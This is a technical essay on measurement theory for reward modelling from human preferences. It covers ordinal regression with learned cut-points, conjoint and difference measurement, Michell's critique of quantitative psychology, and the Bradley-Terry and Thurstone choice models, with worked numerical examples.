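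Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest giving these probabilities a definite meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Their theory assumes only that annotators' numbers are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer a response and annotators can answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then 60% of annotators could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5. The expected loss is then the same as with binary choices, but each label is less noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that this reduces the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

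In their experiments, finer grades helped. A small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when it learned from simple choices, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. But the researchers generated the labels from another reward model in a way that made the assumption hold exactly. The experiments therefore show how much finer grades help if annotators use them to report what share of people would prefer a response. Annotators who follow ordinary guidelines may instead report how much better the response is. For example, almost everyone would prefer a response without a typo to the same response with one, but most would call it only slightly better.

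### Learning the cut-points

Ordinal regression, an old statistical method for data in ordered categories, does not require choosing a number for each grade. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends it for single questionnaire items in human-computer interaction research, and Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to graded comparisons.

The method starts with a latent score, an underlying quantity that nobody observes directly. Here it is the difference between the two rewards, *s* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′). The annotator perceives this difference with some random error. A set of cut-points divides the number line into intervals, one for each grade, and the annotator reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived difference. If ζₖ is the cut-point above grade *k* and the errors follow a logistic distribution, then

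$$
P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s), \qquad P(\text{grade} = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - s)
$$

Suppose there are five grades with cut-points at −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's.

| Grade | Perceived difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | Below −2.5 | 0.03 |
| A slightly better | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0.15 |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
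| B slightly better | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.44 |
| B much better | Above 2.5 | 0.18 |

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the annotator gave. It is 0.82 for "B slightly better" and 1.70 for "B much better". Training adjusts the rewards and the cut-points together, so the outer cut-points can move outwards if annotators rarely choose "much better", and the intervals need not have equal widths. The formula uses only the order of the grades, so numbering them 1, 2 and 300 would give the same rewards as numbering them 1, 2 and 3.

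Afsharrad and colleagues compared this method with margins, scaling and fixed probabilities, using three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their main version, which places the cut-points symmetrically around zero, had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. With Llama and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the best of the older methods. But with the Zephyr model, it scored 76.8%, against 80.7% for fixed probabilities. All the experiments used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

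They also tested whether the reward differences predict the grades. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, ordinal regression predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best of the older models, with cut-points added after training, reached 16.1% and 48.7%. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 22% of pairs have an overall score of 0 and another 33% have a slight preference. If the test pairs are similar, always predicting a tie would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time. Ordinal regression beats this baseline, but not by a huge amount.

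Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. When the ordinal model ranked two responses wrongly, its rewards were off by 0.50 on average, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's were off by 3.83. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to mean that the ordinal model's errors are much less severe. But their method penalises large cut-points, which also keeps the rewards small. To compare the errors, we would have to divide each model's by the typical difference between its rewards.

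### Probabilities for each rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) works with ratings but has no cut-points. Its reward model gives each response a probability of deserving each rating from 1 to 9. If *p*₍c₎ and *p*₍r₎ are these probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, training maximises the probability that the chosen one has the higher rating:

$$
P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t)
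$$

Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4, and the rejected response is certain to get a 5. The chosen response then gets the higher rating with probability 0.6, whatever numbers we use for the ratings, as long as they stay in order.

With the same language model, this loss scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry loss across the benchmarks. In a test on role-playing conversations, it scored 64.3%, compared with 63.5% for Bradley-Terry and 64.2% for Bradley-Terry with a margin. Adding labels that rated each response as good, normal or bad raised the 64.3% to 65.4%.

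But policy training needs a single reward, so the method averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This brings back the assumption that the ratings are equally spaced. In the example, the chosen response gets a reward of 5.8 and the rejected one gets 5. If we lower the label 4 to 1, and lower the labels beneath it to keep the order, the chosen response still has a 0.6 probability of winning, but its reward falls to 4.6, below the rejected response's. Using the most likely rating instead of the average produced many ties and cut accuracy by between 8.7% and 17.5%. Using the win rate against a reference response as the reward would again need only the order of the ratings.

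### What the cut-points leave fixed

Learned cut-points remove the assumption that grades are equally spaced, but the rewards and cut-points still have to lie on an interval scale. The assumed distribution of errors determines the distances on that scale.

Suppose many annotators compare two responses to each of three questions, and the share who say that B is at least slightly better is 50% for a cooking question, 73% for a travel question and 88% for a grammar question. If errors are logistic, the latent scores for the three questions are equally spaced, one logit apart. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has many more extreme values, the distance from travel to grammar is almost twice the distance from cooking to travel. With normally distributed errors, the distance from cooking to travel is 0.62 and the distance from travel to grammar is 0.56. The choice between logistic and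 normal errors, the two most common assumptions, therefore makes little difference here, though it matters more when nearly everyone agrees.

Having several cut-points does make the assumption partly testable. In this example, the odds of "at least slightly better" are 2.7 times as high for the travel question as for the cooking question. If the model is right, the odds of "much better" must also be 2.7 times as high. Statisticians call this condition proportional odds. Testing it on individual pairs would take many more than the three to five annotators per pair in HelpSteer2. (The theory of difference measurement asks when graded comparisons can establish equal intervals without any assumption about errors.)

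A flexible reward model may also leave few errors to learn from. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by a number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large cut-points, and in that case the penalty sets the unit. The choice of unit is harmless, since the developer can adjust the KL penalty to match. But if the model makes no errors on the training data, the grades barely constrain where a reward difference lies within its interval.

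The method also uses the same cut-points for every annotator and every prompt. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and the model will treat them as different opinions about the responses. Shared cut-points could in principle give prompts the common unit that simple choices lack, because a large improvement on one prompt would get a higher grade than a small improvement on another. But under Wang and colleagues' guidelines, a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one whether the question is about a medicine or a film, so an annotator who follows them can't report that the medical error matters more.

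## What would establish equal intervals: conjoint and difference measurement

Ordinal regression gets the distances between rewards from an assumption about how annotators' errors are distributed. Measurement theorists have found two ways to derive distances from order alone. Conjoint measurement uses how people trade one attribute for another, and difference measurement uses their judgements of which differences are larger.

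In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that measurement doesn't require an operation like laying rods end to end. Their theory of conjoint measurement answered the physicist Norman Campbell, who had argued that psychologists couldn't measure anything because they had no such operation. For example, nobody can join two polite responses to make one that is twice as polite. The economist Gérard Debreu had published a version of the result in 1960, and Luce and Suppes think these two papers may have done more than anything else to persuade psychologists that there were other ways to measure.

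### Trading accuracy for politeness

Suppose the responses to a question differ only in accuracy and politeness, and an annotator can rank every combination of the two. The annotator is indifferent between a polite answer with 60% of its facts right and a curt one with 75% right, and also between a polite answer with 75% right and a curt one with 95% right. Going from 60% to 75% and going from 75% to 95% therefore make up for the same loss of politeness. The two steps are equal in value to this annotator, even though one is 15 percentage points and the other is 20. By repeating the procedure, we can divide accuracy into steps of equal value.

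This works only if the ranking satisfies certain conditions. Let (*a*, *x*) be a response with accuracy *a* and politeness *x*, and let ≿ mean "is at least as good as".

*Independence* requires an annotator to rank the accuracy levels in the same order at every level of politeness, and the politeness levels in the same order at every level of accuracy. An annotator who likes politeness in a correct answer but finds it irritating in a wrong one violates independence.

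*Double cancellation* concerns three levels of each attribute:

$$
(a, y) \succsim (b, x) \ \text{ and } \ (b, z) \succsim (c, y) \ \Rightarrow\ (a, z) \succsim (c, x)
$$

If the value of a response is the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for politeness, double cancellation has to hold. Adding the two inequalities on the left puts the scores of *b* and *y* on both sides, where they cancel, leaving the inequality on the right. Without double cancellation, two steps in accuracy could come out equal when we trade them against one change in politeness and unequal when we trade them against another.

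*Solvability* requires that any change in a response's accuracy can be offset by some change in its politeness, leaving the response as good as before. An annotator violates this condition if no amount of politeness could make up for a factual error.

The *Archimedean condition* rules out infinitely large differences. If we keep adding equal steps, however small, we must eventually exceed any given difference.

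Luce and Tukey proved that if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies these conditions, there are scores *f* for accuracy and *g* for politeness such that

$$
(a, x) \succsim (b, y) \iff f(a) + g(x) \ge f(b) + g(y)
$$

Any other scores that reproduce the ranking in this way have the form *r*·*f* + *s* and *r*·*g* + *t*, where *r* is positive and the same for both. Each attribute is therefore on an interval scale, and the two scales share a unit, so gaining one unit of accuracy makes up for losing one unit of politeness.

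Luce and Suppes note that with three or more attributes, double cancellation follows from a stronger form of independence. This independence requires, for example, that an annotator's choice between an accurate, curt answer and a less accurate, polite one not depend on whether the answers are both long or both short.

### A ranking that no sum can reproduce

The table shows how an annotator might rank nine responses, where 9 is the best.

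| | Curt | Polite | Very polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Partly right | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Right | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. This annotator always prefers more accuracy and more politeness, and nothing in the ranking looks irrational.

However, double cancellation fails. The polite, mostly wrong response (3) beats the curt, partly right one (2), so going from curt to polite is worth more than going from mostly wrong to partly right. The very polite, partly right response (8) beats the polite, right one (7), so going from polite to very polite is worth more than going from partly right to right. Adding these steps, going from curt to very polite should be worth more than going from mostly wrong to right. But the curt, right response (6) beats the very polite, mostly wrong one (5). So no scores for accuracy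 and politeness can add up to totals in this order.

The annotator may feel that great courtesy adds nothing to an answer that is mostly wrong. The value of courtesy then depends on how correct the answer is, which a sum of separate values for courtesy and correctness can't represent.

If we swap ranks 5 and 6, the ranking becomes additive. Adding scores of 0, 1 and 4 for accuracy to scores of 0, 2 and 5.5 for politeness gives the same order.

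### Adding attribute scores

Some reward models, such as Wang and colleagues' regression model with five qualities, predict several qualities of a response separately. To train a policy, a developer has to combine these predictions into one reward, most simply with a weighted sum.

A weighted sum of ratings requires more than the conjoint conditions. Suppose annotators rate the three levels of both accuracy and politeness 1, 2 and 3. In the swapped ranking, the polite, mostly wrong response ranks above the curt, partly right one, so a step in politeness must have more weight than a step in accuracy. But the curt, right response ranks above the polite, partly right one, which requires the opposite. No pair of weights reproduces this ranking, although it is additive. The developer would first have to relabel the levels of both attributes, for example as 0, 1 and 4 for accuracy and 0, 2 and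 5.5 for politeness.

No relabelling makes the original ranking additive. The developer would need a term for the interaction between accuracy and politeness, or a reward model that reads the whole response and gives it a single score. Most reward models already work the second way, so a failure of double cancellation doesn't make them wrong, but it means that trade-offs between accuracy and politeness can't establish distances between the rewards.

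Even if all the conditions hold, multiplying the exponentials of the scores represents the same ranking as adding the scores, as Luce and Suppes point out. Suppose three responses have sums of 0, 1 and 2. The exponentials of these are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. If the sums are the rewards, a policy that always gives the middle response has the same expected reward as one that gives each of the others half the time. If the exponentials are the rewards, the second policy has the higher expected reward, 4.2 against 2.7. The annotator's ranking of single responses fits both sets of numbers equally well. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, would call the scale "relatively cardinal", which means it is an interval scale only once we have fixed the form of the representation. To justify averaging the rewards of a policy's responses, a developer also needs evidence about how people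 value mixtures of responses.

### Ordering differences

Annotators could instead say whether A beats B by more than C beats D. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955) gives conditions under which such judgements are enough for an interval scale.

They list eleven axioms. Several are what one would expect, such as that a person can compare any two differences and does so transitively. Others ensure that there are enough objects to compare, for example by requiring a midpoint between any two. The axiom that makes differences behave like lengths says that they add up. Write AB for the size of the difference between A and B, and suppose that B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, and E between D and F. Then

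$$
AB \le DE \ \text{ and } \ BC \le EF \ \Rightarrow\ AC \le DF
$$

If all eleven axioms hold, there is a utility function *u* such that AB is no larger than CD exactly when |*u*(A) − *u*(B)| ≤ |*u*(C) − *u*(D)|. The function is unique up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

Graded comparisons would have to follow the same pattern. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by a grade at least as high as each of those two. If an annotator calls A "slightly better" than B and B "slightly better" than C, but calls D "better" than E and E "better" than F, they can't call A "much better" than C and D only "better" than F. Each grade must also represent the same size of difference for every pair.

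HelpSteer2 can't show whether annotators meet these requirements within a prompt, because it has only two responses to each. Even with more responses, a few grades only roughly determine the distances between them. Suppose there are four responses, each graded "slightly better" than the next, with "better" for responses two places apart and "much better" for the first over the last. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, from worst to best, fit these grades, but so do 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5. Asking annotators which of two differences is larger would narrow the range of possible scores, but it would take many more questions. Four responses have 6 differences and 15 pairs of differences to compare, while six responses have 15 and 105.

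Economists long doubted that it made sense to ask people to compare differences in satisfaction. Baccelli and Mongin trace the idea of such comparisons to 1909, when Vilfredo Pareto considered whether a consumer could compare the satisfaction of moving from one basket of goods to another with the satisfaction of a second move. Pareto thought the answers would be too imprecise for science. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that people's choices could never express such comparisons, so researchers would have to rely on introspection.

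Suppes and Winet describe an experiment that avoids Allen's objection. A housewife who owns no small appliances receives a toaster and a floor waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she trades the toaster, she must prefer the waffle iron to the toaster by at least as much as she prefers the blender to the waxer. They also suggest asking how much she would pay for each exchange. The amounts don't have to be proportional to the differences in utility, as long as she would pay more for a larger difference.

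The trading experiment assumes that the appliances neither complement nor replace one another. If she needs the toaster to make use of the blender, her trade does not reflect two separate differences. Suppes and Winet regard this assumption as a hypothesis that the experiment can test.

The same design would suit language-model feedback. An annotator would see a mediocre answer to a medical question and a mediocre birthday poem, with a better version of each, and choose which one to improve. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem depends on this information being absent. Answers to unrelated questions are also less likely than kitchen appliances to affect each other's value.

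In conjoint terms, each prompt is an attribute and each response to it is a level of that attribute. If the annotator's choices satisfy the axioms, every response gets a score, and the scores are unique up to one multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate added constant for each prompt. These are exactly the changes to the reward that leave the ranking of policies the same. In a variant that covers choices within a prompt, two users ask the same question, and the annotator decides whether to give both response B or to give one A and the other C. This compares a mixture of A and C with the certainty of B, which a ranking of single responses does not settle.

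### Michell's objection

The procedures so far assume that there may be distances to find. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists have no good reason to believe this. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he accuses the field of taking for granted that abilities, traits and attitudes are quantitative, and of hardly noticing that this is a hypothesis. Order alone isn't enough to support the hypothesis, because a quantity must also have an additive structure.

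Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, goes further and describes attributes with ordered degrees but no comparable distances between them. One prison may be more secure than another, but their degrees of security might come from different kinds of things. Michell's most detailed example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live. It lists abilities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing, which people tend to lose in a certain order. Someone who can do everything a neighbour can, plus one more thing, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, and Michell holds that neither is inherently larger.

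The steps between levels of response quality also seem to differ in kind. On the five-point scale that Lambert describes, a response must be correct, clear and useful to move from 3 to 4, and notably helpful to move from 4 to 5. If Michell is right, there is no answer to whether these two steps are equal in size, even with a better questionnaire.

*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) replies that psychologists do test the hypothesis, though only together with other assumptions. Item response models predict the probability of each answer from an unobserved trait. They assume that the trait is quantitative, and researchers reject them when they fit badly. A bad fit doesn't show which of a model's assumptions is wrong, but the same is true of tests throughout science. Some of these models, including the Rasch model, are close to a probabilistic version of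 conjoint measurement.

Michell's rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), rejects this appeal to how science generally works and directs the charge at psychometricians rather than their models. The 2008 paper adds that a good fit proves little when test designers discard the questions that fit badly. It also identifies which observations bear on the hypothesis. Among the nine responses, if one is both more accurate and more polite than another, independence already determines their order. Only comparisons in which one response is more accurate and the other more polite can reveal an additive structure.

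In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi makes three objections to the argument about heterogeneous attributes. First, quantities don't have to consist of uniform stuff, since forces don't. Second, Michell's account seems to imply that people can't even be ordered by independence. If one person can bathe but not climb stairs and another can climb stairs but not bathe, neither has all of the other's abilities, so on that account neither is more independent. Third, many researchers think of the attribute as a single underlying quantity that helps to cause the abilities, rather than as a collection of them, much as early students of heat posited temperature before they could measure it properly. Larroulet Philippi adds that the strength of this last defence depends on the research behind it, and that detailed quantitative theories of most human attributes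 don't yet exist.

Developers of reward models have less to prove than psychologists, because they only need to show that an annotator's trade-offs are consistent enough for a reward to represent them, not that quality is a single hidden quantity. Accuracy and politeness are different kinds of thing, but people give up some of one for more of the other. If those choices satisfy the conjoint axioms, the scores have equal intervals in the sense that equal differences in score represent improvements the annotator would exchange for each other. Michell's argument still gives a reason to doubt that they will, because people who find two improvements hard to compare will probably be inconsistent when trading one for the other.

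### Noise and finite data

The axioms assume that people judge without error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh say of a similarly strict model that few if any psychological scales satisfy such requirements. A test of double cancellation uses three comparisons, so an annotator who gets each one wrong 10% of the time has a 27% chance of getting at least one wrong. In the nine-response example, reversing only the comparison between the responses ranked 5 and 6 turned a failed test into a pass.

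Passing the test may not mean much either. There are 42 ways to rank nine responses so that more accuracy and more politeness are always better, and only 6 of them violate double cancellation. A ranking picked at random from the 42 would pass 86% of the time.

Larger designs are more demanding but allow many more tests. Four levels of each attribute give 16 sets of three rows and three columns to check, and five levels give 100. In *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*, Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016) calculate that a table with 3 rows and 30 columns gives 4,060 such sets.

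They use a statistical method that allows for noise in the observed proportions. It tests how well true probabilities that satisfy the axioms could account for the data. A small reversal may be due to chance, but a large one counts against the axioms. Heene and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of test found violations in data that the Rasch model may fit. A developer therefore can't assume that the axioms hold just because a statistical model fits the choices well.

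No finite set of responses can directly test solvability or the Archimedean condition. Michell explains that researchers can instead test longer versions of double cancellation, with more levels and more inequalities. But with few levels, the distances between them may remain uncertain even if every test succeeds. For example, the swapped ranking fits accuracy scores of 0, 1 and 4, where the second step is three times as large as the first. It also fits accuracy scores of 0, 1 and 10 with politeness scores of 0, 5 and 14.5, where the second accuracy step is nine times as large as the first. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* treats the uniqueness of the scores as a separate question when every attribute has a finite number of levels.

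### A test on chatbot responses

No published study appears to have tested the conjoint axioms on human judgements of language-model responses. The nearest work, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), checks whether the models' own choices satisfy conditions such as transitivity, continuity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last of these requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third becomes available.

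A test on human feedback would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take 20 factual questions and write nine responses to each, one for every combination of three levels of accuracy and three of politeness. They would have to keep the length constant, because politeness usually takes extra words. They would also need a pilot study to set the levels so that neither attribute always outweighs the other. If accuracy always outweighed politeness, double cancellation would hold automatically, and the test would provide no evidence about distances.

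Only 9 of the 36 possible pairs of responses contain one that is more accurate and one that is more polite. Each annotator would judge these 9 pairs for every question, which makes 180 comparisons, plus a few others to check independence. With 20 judgements of each pair, the standard error of an even split is about 11 percentage points, so the study could detect clear violations but not subtle ones. Fifty annotators at $0.50 per comparison would cost $4,500. Researchers should analyse each annotator separately, because a majority vote can violate the axioms even if every individual satisfies them. They would also have to assume that "partly right" is about equally bad for all 20 questions.

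A second part could use trades to test whether differences add up. Suppose one prompt has responses A, B and C, from worst to best, and an unrelated prompt has D, E and F. If an annotator would rather replace D with E than A with B, and would rather replace E with F than B with C, they should also rather replace D with F than A with C. Some of the trades should involve two users with the same question, since policy training also has to weigh different responses to one prompt. Annotators might object to giving one user a much worse answer than the other, whatever the total benefit. The value of one user's answer would then depend on what the other user got, and independence would fail.

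## How the Bradley-Terry model gets distances from choice frequencies

Conjoint and difference measurement both rely on questions that feedback datasets rarely contain. Bradley-Terry reward modelling uses ordinary pairwise choices, and gets the distance between two responses from how often people choose one over the other. If people pick B over A 73% of the time, B's reward is one logit higher than A's, and if they pick B 88% of the time, the difference is two logits.

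By the 1960s psychologists had derived this rule in two ways, one from a condition on the choices and one from a theory of the mental process behind them.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which covers choices from sets of any size, requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. Suppose annotators see three responses together and pick A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. The odds of B against A are 3 to 1. The axiom requires the same odds without C, so annotators who see only A and B should pick B 75% of the time.

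To get from here to the Bradley-Terry formula, give each response a strength *v* in proportion to its share of the choices, here 1, 3 and 6. Under the axiom, choices from any smaller set are also in proportion to these strengths. For a pair of responses *a* and *b*, the probability of choosing *a* is therefore

$$
P(a, b) = \frac{v(a)}{v(a) + v(b)}
$$

Now let the reward *r* be the logarithm of *v*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *v*(*a*) gives

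$$
P(a, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)
$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. The rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1.10 and 1.79.

The choices determine the strengths up to a positive multiplier, so the strengths form a ratio scale. Multiplying every strength by the same number adds a constant to every reward. The rewards therefore have an arbitrary zero, but the formula fixes their unit as the logit.

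Taking the logarithm is a convention, though. Baccelli and Mongin point out that ratios between the strengths fit the choices just as well as differences between the rewards do. Averaging the strengths instead of the rewards could rank policies differently, as happened with attribute scores and their exponentials.

The axiom is also hard to test directly. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that Luce's original result needs data on every possible set of options, which most experiments and surveys can't collect. Developers mostly collect choices between two options.

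### Thurstone's random impressions

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a different starting point in 1927. Each time someone considers an option, they get an impression of its value that varies randomly around a fixed level. Write the impression of response *a* as *r*(*a*) + ε(*a*), where ε(*a*) is the random error. The person picks whichever response makes the better impression at that moment, so

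$$
P(a, b) = \Pr\big(\varepsilon(b) - \varepsilon(a) < r(a) - r(b)\big)
$$

The frequency of choosing *a* thus depends on the difference between the rewards, along a curve set by the distribution of the difference between the errors. Thurstone assumed normal errors, which give a cumulative normal curve. If the difference between the errors is logistic instead, the curve is σ and the model is Bradley-Terry. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, presents Adams and Messick's proof that, when the errors are independent, only the logistic distribution makes Thurstone's theory agree with Luce's axiom about pairs.

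The difference between two errors with a Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, has a logistic distribution. The proof converts the errors to waiting times. If ε has a Gumbel distribution, then e^(−ε) has an exponential distribution, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. The response with the highest *r* + ε has the shortest waiting time e^(−ε)/*v*, where *v* = e^*r*. Because of the division by *v*, each wait ends at an average rate of *v*. If two waits start together, the chance that the wait for *a* ends first is its share of the total rate, *v*(*a*)/(*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)). This is Luce's formula again, and the same argument works for any number of responses.

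Yellott also offers a reason to expect Gumbel errors. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is offered two identical servings of each drink instead of one, the chance that they choose coffee should presumably stay the same. Among Thurstone's models with independent errors, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees this. With *k* servings of each drink, the choice depends on the best impression that each drink makes across its servings. Taking the best of *k* Gumbel errors raises every drink's impressions by the same amount, log *k*, and changes nothing else. Taking the best of *k* normal errors also narrows their spread, so the favourite drink would be chosen more often.

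This argument assumes that the impressions of identical cups vary independently. If two identical cups always make the same impression as each other, duplicates change nothing under any distribution.

Yellott shows that error distributions other than the Gumbel can also produce logistic differences, so a researcher would need choices among three options, rather than pairs, to single out the Gumbel. Pairwise choices also don't reveal any error that two responses share, because it cancels. If a generous mood raises an annotator's opinion of both responses equally, it won't change which one they pick.

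### How much the curve matters

Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively and suggested that other researchers might try triangular and other shapes. For moderate preferences, the choice of distribution makes little difference. Suppose people choose *a* over *b* 73% of the time and *b* over *c* equally often. Under the logistic model, the odds multiply, so *a* should beat *c* 88% of the time. Under the normal model, we convert each percentage to a number of standard deviations, add the two and convert back, which gives 89%.

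Yellott describes another model, which Dawkins proposed in 1969. For pairs, it is equivalent to assuming that error differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle. The model predicts 85%.

| How often *a* beats *b*, and *b* beats *c* | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% each | 88% for *a* over *c* | 89% | 85% |
| 95% each | 361 to 1 for *a* over *c* | About 2,000 to 1 | 199 to 1 |

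When each step is 95%, the models' predictions differ widely, but it is hard to collect enough data to choose between them. In 1,000 comparisons of *a* and *c*, the models predict that *c* will win about 3 times, once or not at all, and 5 times respectively. The moderate case isn't much easier. Distinguishing 88% from 89% would take about 4,000 judgements of the same pair, even if we knew the other two frequencies exactly.

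The curve also determines how large a distance a near-certain preference implies. If people choose one response over another 99.9% of the time, the distance between the two is about 7 times the distance for a 73% preference under the logistic model, 5 times under the normal and 10 times under the Laplace. A developer who trains a policy on the logistic version is relying on the ratio of 7. The evidence for that ratio over 5 or 10 would come from the rare cases where people choose the response they usually reject, and a dataset may not contain any.

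### What the frequencies have to satisfy

We can ask, without choosing a curve, whether choice frequencies can support distances at all. Theorists have identified a series of increasingly demanding conditions for this.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if people choose *a* over *b* at least half the time and *b* over *c* at least half the time, they also choose *a* over *c* at least half the time. When this condition holds, a finite set of responses can be ranked, which supports an ordinal scale. When it fails, the majority preferences form a cycle that no scores can reproduce. Training will still produce scores, but *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that they can be difficult to interpret.

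*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that when people usually choose *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, they choose *a* over *c* at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If *a* beats *b* 70% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60% of the time, *a* must beat *c* at least 70% of the time. A moderate version requires only 60%. The strong condition holds whenever choices depend only on the responses' positions along a line because, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, the distance from *a* to *c* is then at least as large as the distance from *a* to *b* or from *b* to *c*.

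Strong transitivity doesn't provide distances between options. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2018) cites Tversky and Russo's result that a slightly stricter version holds exactly when each option can be given a score so that the probability of choosing *a* over *b* rises with the score of *a* and falls with the score of *b*. Because the probability need not depend on the *difference* between the scores, we can transform the scores with any increasing function and adjust the formula to match, so the scale is only ordinal.

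One of Ryan's examples satisfies strong transitivity but has no difference scale. Among four options, *a* beats *b* and *c* beats *d* equally often, 56% of the time. If frequencies reflected distances, the distance from *a* to *b* would equal the distance from *c* to *d*. Adding the distance from *b* to *c* to both would then make *a* as far from *c* as *b* is from *d*. But *a* beats *c* 75% of the time, while *b* beats *d* 83% of the time.

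The *quadruple condition*, which Debreu used in 1958, rules this out:

$$
P(a, b) \ge P(c, d) \ \Rightarrow\ P(a, c) \ge P(b, d)
$$

Every model in which frequencies rise with the difference between two scores satisfies the condition, whether the curve is logistic, normal or something else.

People's choices can violate the Bradley-Terry model for sensible reasons. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) imagine buyers choosing between four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. If one car travels at least 10 kilometres per litre further than the other, everyone chooses it. Otherwise people choose by comfort, with some random variation. The second car always beats the fourth because of its fuel economy, while the first beats the third 87.5% of the time because of comfort. Under the model, the first should beat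 the third at least as often as the second beats the fourth, because the first beats the second 75% of the time and the third beats the fourth 62.5% of the time. Annotators who reject any response with a dangerous error and otherwise choose by style could produce the same pattern.

Shah and colleagues prove that, for four or more items, some choice frequencies satisfy strong transitivity but are far from any that a difference model can produce, whatever its curve. When they simulated such data and fitted Thurstone's model, the error in the predicted probabilities didn't shrink as the number of items grew.

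Even when the quadruple condition holds, the choice frequencies for a few responses don't determine the distances between them. Suppose *a* beats *b* 70% of the time, *b* beats *c* 60% of the time and *a* beats *c* 78% of the time. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 put the three differences in the right order, but so do 101, 1 and 0. Debreu's theorem therefore adds a continuity requirement, which Ryan calls solvability. If *a* beats one response more than 80% of the time and another less than 80% of the time, there must be some response that it beats exactly 80% of the time. The same must hold for every other percentage.

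With enough responses to satisfy this requirement, we can look for a response *d* that loses to *a* exactly as often as it beats *c*, which places it halfway between them. Repeating the search divides the range into smaller and smaller equal steps, which gives an interval scale. We don't have to assume a curve, because we can read it off the scale afterwards. There may well be enough possible responses to a prompt for this to work approximately, but finding each midpoint would take many judgements of the same pairs.

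The *product rule* is the condition behind Bradley-Terry itself. It requires the odds to multiply around any three responses:

$$
\frac{P(a, c)}{P(c, a)} = \frac{P(a, b)}{P(b, a)} \times \frac{P(b, c)}{P(c, b)}
$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C add up to the log-odds of A beating C. If this holds for every three responses, we can pick any response as the zero and set the reward of each other response to its log-odds of beating that one. The log-odds for any other pair then equal the difference between their rewards, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. This works even with only three responses, so we no longer need continuity. The logistic curve now determines the distances between rewards, as the midpoints did before.

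| Condition | If *a* beats *b* 70% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60%, how often must *a* beat *c*? | Scale it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Ordinal |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% | Ordinal |
| Quadruple condition | More than 70%, and equally often for any other three responses with the same two frequencies | Interval if continuity also holds |
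| Product rule | 78% | Interval, with the logit as the unit |

The statistician Leonard Savage described a case that challenges the last of these. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the pony. He also can't decide between the pony and a better bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the bicycle. But he would pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he chooses the option he leans towards 52% of the time in each of the first two choices, the product rule predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time. Baccelli and Mongin report that Luce and Suppes discussed the objection at length and admitted that they couldn't fully answer it.

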